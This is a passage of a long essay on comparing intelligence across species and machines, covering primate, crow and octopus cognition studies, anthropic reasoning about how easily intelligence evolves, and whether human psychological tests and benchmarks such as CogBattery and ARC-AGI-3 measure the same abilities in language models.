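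Biologists can use the family tree to correct statistically for shared ancestry, but the methods tend to perform poorly with fewer than 20 species, and most studies include fewer than that. ManyPrimates, the international collaboration behind both 2019 papers by Altschul and colleagues, set out to solve this problem by pooling animals from many institutions. Its pilot study tested short-term memory in 176 animals from 12 species at 11 sites. None of the 574 studies in the review had included more species or sites, yet 12 species was still too few for a reliable analysis of the family tree. The project kept collecting data, and ManyPrimates' *Get involved* page lists a further paper on the evolution of primate short-term memory from 2022.

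There is also a limit to what more primates can add. Suppose we want to know what intelligent animals are typically like, and we have tested *n* species. If shared ancestry makes the results of any two of them correlate at *r*, then

effective number of independent species = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

When *r* is 0.5, 12 species count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Testing 500 species raises the figure only to 1.996, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2. Real family trees are less uniform, since some primates are much more closely related than others. The calculation still shows why one distantly related species can add more evidence about intelligence in general than another dozen monkey species. Researchers do need the extra monkey species for questions about primates themselves, such as which of them remember best.

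### A test of 36 species

In *The evolution of self control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, ranging well beyond the primates, on two tests of inhibition much like those the tamarins and pheasants took. In the first, the animal watched the experimenter move food from its usual place to a new one. In the second, it practised taking food from the end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one.

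Brain volume, unadjusted for body size, was the best predictor of a species' performance, and social group size was a poor one. Among primates, species with more varied diets tended to do better. These results seem to support placing very different animals on a single scale, on which larger brains give more self-control.

However, most of the animals were primates or other mammals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to score reliably above chance on the task with the moved food. It also notes that in MacLean's own analysis brain size was related to performance among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The pattern across 36 species may therefore hold mostly within one branch of the primates. The reanalysis doesn't establish that the other groups lack self-control, because its test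 for birds included only three species.

The tasks are also a narrow measure of self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* praises the size of the data set but denies that the results show how self-control evolved. Researchers usually reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, which is much more demanding than not bumping into a transparent wall. The link with diet may not hold more widely either. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study of pheasants in which birds that were worse at reaching around barriers had more varied diets.

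### Crows and parrots

Birds are a good test of whether brain size matters outside the primates, since their ancestors separated from ours over 300 million years ago and their brains are small. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that members of the crow family matched great apes at this kind of restraint. The title of *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a similar result for a perching bird with an even smaller brain. Absolute brain volume therefore can't be the right scale for comparing birds and primates.

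The number of neurons (nerve cells) explains part of the puzzle. *Bird brains* describes a study by Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows). These birds had about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass, because their neurons are smaller and more tightly packed. Extra weight makes flying harder, which probably favoured compact brains.

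The figures below for birds and monkeys come from AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The figure for humans comes from *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and the figure for octopuses comes from *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*.

| Animal | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|
| Human | 86 |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 |
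| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 |
| Rook | 1.5 |
| Octopus (whole nervous system) | 0.5 |

Animals with similar total numbers of neurons can differ greatly in where those neurons are. The pallium is the outer part of the forebrain, and in mammals it consists mainly of the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control movement and may also contribute to thought. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for every 100 neurons in the cerebellum, mammals have on average 26 in the pallium, songbirds 98 and parrots 160. We therefore can't decide whether a macaw and a squirrel monkey count as equals just by counting their neurons, because the answer depends on which neurons we think matter.

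Bird and mammal brains also differ in layout. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers with neurons arranged in columns, whereas the bird pallium consists of clusters. But the two did not evolve entirely independently. The most common type of neuron in the mammalian cortex is also common in the bird pallium and dates back to an early vertebrate ancestor. *NSF Workshop Report* adds that the sensory parts of the bird pallium show some evidence of layers and columns.

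AI Impacts tried to compare birds and primates directly. It chose a larger-brained and a smaller-brained animal from each group, matching the birds to the primates by neuron count, and gave 83 people anonymised descriptions of the animals' behaviour in the wild. On balance, the participants judged the two larger-brained animals more intelligent, mainly because those animals use tools. They rated neither birds nor primates higher overall. This fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than the type of brain, but the evidence is weak because the participants took tool use as a strong sign of intelligence, so the survey partly measured how closely each animal resembles humans.

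AI Impacts used a survey because researchers had given hardly any of the same laboratory tasks to both birds and primates.

### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and can use tools, solve problems and find their way around, and some play. Cuttlefish, their close relatives, seem to remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which one cue signals different outcomes depending on where or how the animal learned about it. When the animal sees the cue again, it can choose correctly only if it recalls which situation applies.

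Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are especially useful for testing theories about why intelligence evolves. Many researchers think primates became intelligent mainly because living in groups was difficult. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a 2026 study, describes cephalopods as asocial animals whose intelligence evolved independently. Most of them die young, breed only once and live largely alone, so social life can't be necessary for flexible learning or tool use, though it may have been necessary for what humans did with those abilities. More primate studies couldn't have shown this if every primate had inherited some form of social life.

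The octopus evidence is thin, however. *Pull or Push?*, a 2016 study of octopuses solving a puzzle, calls experimental data on octopus cognition scarce. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) treats how far these animals' nervous systems have converged with those of vertebrates as an open question. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against assuming that an octopus has less of what humans have, because an animal's body and way of life determine how it explores the world, and so what and how it learns. If that is right, octopuses may be most valuable for showing what our tests fail to measure.

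### What is left of the word "only"

Birds and octopuses, both only distantly related to primates, provide reference points for memory, problem solving and tool use beyond humans and primates. Elephants and dolphins could add others within the mammals. It is more plausible that primates are the only *well-measured* animals than that they are the only reference points, but even among primates, the good measurements cover only a few species.

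"Only" is accurate for cumulative technology. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves and pass on ways of using them, and one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. But nobody has found crows improving their tools over generations until they had something no single crow could invent. No octopus, parrot, elephant or non-human ape has developed technology comparable to ours either. So Bakshi's "sample of one" is correct if general intelligence requires the ability to develop cumulative technology, but not if flexible problem solving is enough.

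The absence of a second technological species isn't good evidence that such species are hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that humans have driven many animals to extinction and are the dominant tool users. If the first technological species tends to prevent others from developing, it will usually be alone even if such species evolve easily.

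### Wider samples and fairer tests

Comparative psychologists generally respond to these gaps by asking for more species and for tests that suit each one, because they can't assume that a task measures the same ability in every animal. Parrots, for example, are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, which is the more demanding form of self-control. If they do badly on the transparent cylinder task, the task may be at fault, and the title of *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises this question. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* adds that animal research largely lacks the routine checks used on human test batteries, such as whether the same individual gets a similar score twice.

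Tests that are better fitted to each species are harder to compare. Suppose apes pass 80 percent of trials on a test for hands, and octopuses pass 60 percent on a version for arms with suckers. The octopuses may have less of the ability, or their version may be harder. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and a typical study of seven animals is far too small for the usual statistical checks.

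ManyPrimates looked for a compromise in its memory study. At every site, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and let the animal choose after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Sites could vary the size of the cups and board, the type of food, and whether they tested animals alone or in a group. As expected, the animals did better after shorter delays, and closely related species performed similarly.

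A task with several delays also helps separate poor memory from other difficulties with the test. Suppose species A finds the food in 90 percent of trials with no delay and 70 percent after 30 seconds, and species B in 70 and 60 percent. B scores lower after 30 seconds, but it also scores lower when it hardly has to remember anything, so its problem may be with the cups. Comparing the drops, 20 points for A and 10 for B, removes any fixed disadvantage of this kind, but not one that grows with the delay, such as a tendency to be distracted by neighbours. The method should work well for lemurs and chimpanzees, which can all take much the same test. It helps less with an octopus, which might need a completely different test.

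### The observation selection effect

Even perfect tests of every living animal would cover evolution on only one planet, and we could only have observed a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only cases containing observers can be observed. Shulman and Bostrom examine it because several writers had argued that, since blind evolution produced intelligence here, intelligence must be fairly easy to produce and so within reach of engineers.

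Suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets in the universe. On the easy hypothesis, human-like intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of them, so 10¹⁹ planets have observers. On the hard hypothesis, it arises on 1 in 10 billion, so 10¹⁰ planets have observers. In both cases, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. If the hard hypothesis is true, any observers who conclude from this that intelligence evolves easily are wrong.

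Philosophers disagree about what our own existence tells us in such a case. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the two leading rules:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells us to reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class, the group we count ourselves among. If this group is all evolved intelligent beings, then 100 percent of its members find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. Our existence favours neither.
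- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells us to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist in a situation like ours. The easy hypothesis has 10¹⁹/10¹⁰ = 10⁹ times as many planets with observers, so our existence favours it by a factor of a billion.

The rules also disagree about simpler cases. In one, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people and don't yet know your room number. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely, while under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely because it results in 100 times as many people. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten, which was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails under SSA, while the two are equally likely under SIA. Careful people have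 found both answers reasonable.

SIA almost settles whether intelligence evolves easily before any fossil evidence is considered. With a more extreme hard hypothesis, on which intelligence arises on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, someone who accepts SIA should stay confident that intelligence evolves easily even if all the other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable. SIA also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided the probability of this was above zero to begin with. Many people find these conclusions too strong for an argument that uses so little evidence. SSA avoids them, but its answers can depend on who belongs in the reference class, and other facts must settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

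### What convergence can add

Under SSA, the most useful facts are those that observers would not necessarily see. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. Suppose that either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers also have animals that echolocate, and that we initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Intelligent beings can evolve on a planet without such animals, so finding echolocating bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

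Crows and octopuses are evidence of the same kind. Humans had to have intelligent ancestors, but nothing about our existence required intelligent animals outside our own line of descent. If getting from a worm-like ancestor to a tool-using animal took extraordinary luck, we wouldn't expect it to have happened several times on one planet. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists the possibilities that remain:

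- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems.
- Reaching the level of a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee is easy, but going on to human intelligence takes extraordinary luck.
- The luck came earlier, and gave the common ancestor a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

Convergence can't rule out a lucky step early in evolution, because all these animals would have inherited its result. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies, for instance, look very different, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Nervous systems like ours may depend on a similar inheritance. A crow's brain may also work in a way that can't be scaled up to human intelligence, just as a program that beats everyone at chess may be useless for anything else. If so, we could infer little about how easily human intelligence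 evolves from how easily crow intelligence does.

### What timing can add

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. The physicist Brandon Carter took this as a sign that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will evolve on only a few planets, and any intelligent species will still find that it evolved before its planet became uninhabitable. Intelligence could also typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable, but that would be a coincidence, since the two have unrelated causes. The argument depends on starting with almost no idea how long intelligence takes to evolve.

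Timing also limits how many lucky breaks there were. Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the whole habitable period. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about the same time. The time left over at the end will also be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks. In the simplest model, with *n* hard steps that have to happen in order,

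share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth = (fraction of the habitable period used)ⁿ

With 4.4 of 5.5 billion years used, the fraction is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

A few hard steps would therefore be unsurprising in this model, but a hundred would be nearly impossible. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last one led to humans, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million would be only about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 percent. A long series of lucky breaks in that period is thus very unlikely, which is compatible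 with Yudkowsky's view that hominid evolution met no sharply rising difficulty.

But one hard step would be enough to make human-like intelligence extremely rare, and as with the locks, we can't tell from the timing how hard it was. Crows and octopuses can't help us estimate that either, because neither has taken the step.

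## Whether tests built on humans measure the same thing in machines

Someone has to redesign a test made for people before an octopus can take it, but a computer program can often take the test unchanged because many tests need only text. The program's score then looks just like a person's, though it may not mean the same thing.

### A program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. The program recognised the type of each question by matching set phrases such as "What is the next number in the sequence", then applied a rule for that type. It could continue a series of numbers or letters and search a word list for letters that complete several words, as "de" completes "ma", "fa" and "chara". When it couldn't handle a multiple-choice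 question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the mark that guessing would earn on average, such as a fifth of a mark for one with five options.

The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests that relied on arithmetic and patterns, and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by putting most of the questions into a suitable format by hand. Even a small change in phrasing could make it fail, and they expected it to fail any test made up of unfamiliar question types.

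Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It was written to show that IQ tests don't suit machines, not that the program was intelligent. The program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, a set of letter puzzles whose difficulty Hernández-Orallo had calculated mathematically. A program written for one kind of question can therefore score well even on a test that doesn't rely on human scores.

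### Why a score predicts less in a machine

An IQ test takes an hour or two and samples very few of the things a person can do. It is useful because the results predict how the person will do at other things. Suppose that, among people, skill at completing series correlates at 0.6 with skill at planning. Someone who is two standard deviations above average at series then has an expected planning score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. A program might complete series equally well and be unable to plan at all, so a correlation found in people can't be used to predict its planning score.

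Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, trace the problem to the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of methods for answering IQ questions. Testers rarely need to state this because it is obviously true of a human or an ape, but it may be false of a computer, which could get a respectable IQ and be "next to useless" at anything else.

Researchers can't easily work out new correlations for machines, because a correlation requires a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous. A programmer can build a machine that fails the questions humans find easy and passes the ones they find hard, so we can't even assume that a test's questions have the same order of difficulty for machines as for humans.

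Human results are also a poor guide to which tasks are hard for machines. Completing a series depends strongly on *g*, the general factor in human test scores, yet simple programs do it well. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with *g*, but for years programs were so much worse at it than people that websites used it to keep them out.

The example of the 2003 program doesn't apply directly to language models, which aren't lists of rules for IQ questions and can do many things that no IQ test covers. Roitblat (2025) discusses language models themselves in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, pointing out that their training text includes many tests and much of the material that test designers draw on. Twenty hours of practice raises a person's score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by 115 points, and a language model has had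 far more practice. Roitblat concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, since one can't tell from a correct answer whether the machine used a general method or one that works only on the test.

He is right that success alone doesn't show how the answers were reached, but this is equally true of people. We trust a person's score because we know something about how people solve such problems and what they have seen before. We could learn the same about a machine by giving it new questions, changing their form or examining how it computes its answers. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a score on its own, but it doesn't show that the tests have "no validity".

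### Two opposite mistakes

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, name two ways of misjudging a machine. Artificial mind projection means inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour alone. Artificial mind blindness means denying that a machine has any psychological organisation because it isn't biological. People who work with the technology can make the first mistake too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and becoming more so. One assumption they question is that language models should take benchmarks originally meant for humans.

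Both mistakes come from assuming that behaviour directly shows ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident, or lose track of a long sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker still knows the grammar, and the errors come from a slip or limited working memory.

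Psychologists have used this distinction to design fairer tests. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, apparently because they were surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees that hear English don't learn to speak it, but that might only be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. To get around this, researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This makes it more likely that chimpanzees and humans differ in their competence at language, and not only in their ability to produce speech.

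Firestone proposes similar adjustments for machines. Experimenters can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, many image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so one may make what looks like a ridiculous mistake, such as labelling a meaningless pattern "armadillo". A person can say that the picture shows nothing in particular. To compare them fairly, experimenters would have to give the person the same list.

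### How a capable model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a good result shows competence, but seldom doubt that a bad result shows a lack of it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that does not mention knowledge. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence, and they describe three other reasons why a model might fail.

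One problem is that a test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. To answer the question, a model has to make an explicit judgement about language. People who speak correctly without knowing the rules can also find this hard.

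A test that places extra demands on only the humans or only the machines distorts the comparison between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models with verbs in deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

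A model may also have too little opportunity to compute. Many language models do better on difficult problems if they can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that could instead repeat an internal calculation as many times as the experimenters chose. One question concerned someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something is too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after few repetitions, and "glow sticks" after more.

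The third reason is interference inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network developed a general method for these sums, but for a while the answers it had memorised during training interfered with its results on new sums. Anyone who looked only at its test scores at that stage would have concluded that it had not learned the method.

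Researchers risk explaining away every failure this way. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or surpass average people at letter analogies, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a counting program.

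Millière and Rathkopf think the difficulty with counting could explain the result. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. But keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of this kind of analogy. Giving a model a tool that only counts could help decide between the two explanations. If the model then solves the scrambled problems, counting was the obstacle. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely. Without such a check, people can defend any claim about any model by appealing to "competence under ideal conditions", because they can always imagine better conditions.

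### When a machine uses a different method

The second bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a machine which solves problems differently from humans can't have a general ability to solve them, even when it succeeds. In their example, a machine with a method of adding that works for any numbers is competent at addition, even if no human adds that way. A machine that looks up sums in a huge table isn't, because it can't deal with a sum that isn't in the table.

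Earlier researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send information back to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary. They also warn that a human reference point can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results.

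People can also misjudge human performance. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner used the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to neural networks, and argues that critics scrutinise the machine's score much more than the choice of human comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives grammar tests as an example, since researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. Researchers should give less weight to any superficial errors a model makes, and should also count people's errors if those reveal more about their competence than linguists usually assume.

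Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human cognition may be the only proper standard, because humans are the only indisputable examples of thinking that uses language, and language models learned from human writing. They accept that research has to start by comparing models with people. But they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that a machine must meet. As researchers learn how models work, they may replace the human categories with others that explain the models better.

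This is a sensible answer for research into how machines work, but it has a drawback that they don't discuss. We can measure two systems on a common scale only if the same categories apply to both. If the best description of a language model eventually uses abilities that people don't have, we may understand the model better but be less able to compare it with a person.

### Thirteen human experiments on 54 models

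In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people much more widely than earlier studies had. They turned 13 standard psychological experiments into text, gave them to 54 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and compared the results with published data from people. The models came from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen, and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

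In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, which is harder when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The models received the ink colour as a written label and had to ignore the word. In the 2-back task, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Measure | People | Models |
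|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| 2-back | Ordinary non-matching letters called a match | 7% | 33% |
| Go/no-go | Responses when the subject should hold back | 21% | 25% |
| False beliefs | Correct answers about where a character will look | 98% | 77% |
| Digit span | Accuracy on nine digits forwards | 33% | 75% |
| Digit span | Accuracy on three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
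| Word list | Words recalled from 16 on the first attempt | 7.2 | 13.5 |

Models often show the same effects as people while making different mistakes. When asked to name the colour a word is printed in, both are less accurate if the word names a different colour. But in those cases models answered with the word 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. A researcher who checked only whether the conflict makes the task harder would conclude that models behave like humans.

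The word-list test, for example, measures something different in a model than in a person. A person has to remember the words, but in the text version they stay in the model's input, so it can copy most of them at the first attempt. Unlike people, the model didn't improve with repetition. Hou and colleagues say that the results don't estimate learning or retention.

The tests of self-knowledge had a similar problem. Models answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Hou and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5, people scored 0.71 and models scored 0.57, so the models' ratings were a worse guide to whether their answers were right. For 41 models, Hou and colleagues could also use the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. These separated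 right from wrong answers at 0.76, slightly better than people's ratings. The probabilities therefore contained information that the models' confidence ratings didn't express, much as Hu and Frank's models had more grammatical ability than they could report.

In another task, models sorted strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including one that was right 87 percent of the time and always bet low. When Hou and colleagues renamed the bets A and B, and swapped which letter meant the larger bet, most models kept choosing the same letter. The task measures awareness of one's own knowledge in people, but in these models it mostly measured a preference for a label.

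### Does size bring models closer to people?

Nine models had at least 27 billion parameters and answered without working through the problem first. Their Stroop error rate was only 4 points higher than people's, compared with 32 points for the whole group. On the 2-back task, however, their rate of false matches was 35 points higher than people's, compared with 26 points for the whole group. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 percent of all the models scored more than one human standard deviation from the human average, and larger models weren't consistently closer.

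A machine can differ from the human average because it performs better. In the go/no-go task, none of the nine large models responded when it should have held back, whereas people made this error 21 percent of the time. The more capable of two machines can therefore score lower on a test of how closely they resemble humans.

No people took the text versions, so part of each difference may come from rewriting the task. Time pressure is often what makes such tasks hard for people, and the models had none. Only three of the 54 models could reason at length before answering, and only those three were better than people at telling real matches from misleading ones on the 2-back task. No closed models, such as OpenAI's, were tested, so the results don't describe language models in general.

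### A general factor among models

The search for *g* in animals was difficult partly because researchers struggled to find enough animals to test. The same search is much easier in language models, because thousands of them have published test results. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used such results in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) to look for a positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between test scores that *g* summarises in people. They argued that a reliable general factor would be evidence that models have abilities beyond narrow specialities, and would justify giving each model a single overall score. But their subtitle leaves open whether the pattern indicates artificial general intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

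Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with psychological tasks. The first principal component accounted for 39 percent of the variance in the models' scores on 13 tasks, compared with about 8 percent if the tasks were unrelated. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They note that earlier benchmark studies had also found a link with scale. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the component still accounted for 27 percent of the variance.

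Model size may affect the correlations between tests much as age does in children. If we tested children aged four to fourteen, scores on nearly all mental tests would correlate strongly because older children do better on them, so psychologists take account of age before they look for *g*. Comparing models of very different sizes creates a similar problem. Most of a "general ability" found among them could reflect how much computing power their developers used.

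The remaining 27 percent is harder to interpret. Some models may process information better than others of the same size, and some may have trained on more or better text, which would raise their scores on many tests even if they learn no better. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so, like related species, they are not independent samples. To separate ability from training data, researchers would need to train models of one size on different texts, and different designs on the same text, and see which change shifts scores on all the tests together.

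Even a clear general factor among AI models need not be the same as human *g*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that researchers can't carry factors over from one population to a very different one, and that the population of machines changes quickly. Hou and colleagues looked at the level below the general factor, where theories of human intelligence place groups of abilities such as memory and reasoning. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups by the research tradition each came from: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If these groups correspond to abilities in the AI models, a model's score on one working memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general level predicts.

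Adding the groups reduced prediction error by 3 percent, an improvement too uncertain to distinguish from zero. About 15 percent of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. Psychologists' labels for these tasks therefore had no reliable predictive advantage.

This doesn't prove that the models lack such abilities. When simulated groups were about as strong as those in human data, comparing them with random groupings nearly always showed the difference, but the improvement in prediction was clear in only 26 of 100 cases. Among people who took five of the tasks, tasks from the same group correlated more strongly than others, unlike in the models, but the difference between people and models was too uncertain to rely on. So the fact that a test measures working memory in people is not enough reason to give a model a "working memory score".

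### Tests made for machines

One response is to stop adapting human tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think the right test depends on how much testers know about the subject. IQ tests work well for people because testers can assume a great deal about them. Testers could give a known type of machine tests designed for that type, or even inspect its program. A machine they know nothing about would need a universal test, which would be less precise and less efficient.

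Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work at an AI company, propose profiles made specifically for artificial agents. These would measure, among other things, whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, how easily a user can talk it into a false belief, and whether it can keep track of where its information came from. They want tests that change during the conversation and generate new situations, because a model can learn to produce the phrases of a careful answer, such as "I may be wrong", without being careful about how likely it is to be wrong.

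Such profiles are likely to be more useful than an IQ for deciding whether a hospital can rely on a system, but they are less independent of humans than the name suggests. Calibration, suggestibility and the statistical methods all come from human psychology. More importantly, a test made for machines needs its own evidence that a good score predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Removing the human items doesn't supply that evidence, as the case of the C-test and the 2003 program showed.

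Machine-specific tests also can't show how a machine compares with a person, which is what many people want to know. That comparison requires a task that both can do, and ARC is the best-known attempt to provide one.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments that the subject has to explore. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments. The best AI model scored about 0.5 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

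A human score of "100 percent" may not describe a typical person, because it depends on how the testers combine people's results. Suppose ten people try each environment, each has an even chance of solving it, and it counts as solvable if at least two succeed. The chance that fewer than two succeed is 11 in 1,024, so the group would solve about 99 percent of the environments, while the average person would solve 50 percent. On these invented figures, a machine that scored 62.7 percent would be well below the group but above the average person. A baseline of this kind shows that a test is fair to humans, but it doesn't show how a machine compares with individual people.

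On the day of the 62.7 percent result, the ARC Prize Foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent for the same model. The scores differed because the model ran in different harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a language model that controls how the model is called. It writes the instructions, processes the answers, runs tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The lower score came from a standard harness that doesn't favour any company, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model has in view.

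The two scores differ by 37.2 points, more than the 32.5 points between Claude Opus 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness in September. The Foundation treats the standard-harness score as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models with one another, but it is less clear which score to compare with human scores.

If the standard harness merely prevented the model from using an ability it had, the higher score is the better estimate of the model's competence. This would fit Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's universal tests, which keep a subject's best result over all suitable interfaces. But the better harness may also do part of the task. People exploring an unfamiliar environment have to decide for themselves what is worth remembering. If the harness makes some of those decisions for the model, the score measures the two together and partly reflects the intelligence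 of the engineers who designed the harness.

Experiments could show how much each explanation contributes. Testers could switch off the harness's features one at a time, or give the same harness to weaker models. If the harness only removed an obstacle, it should help a model only as much as the model's own ability allows. If a very simple program also did well with it, the harness would be solving much of the problem. Following Firestone, testers could also change the conditions for people, for instance by showing them the environments as text and hiding most of what they had already seen.

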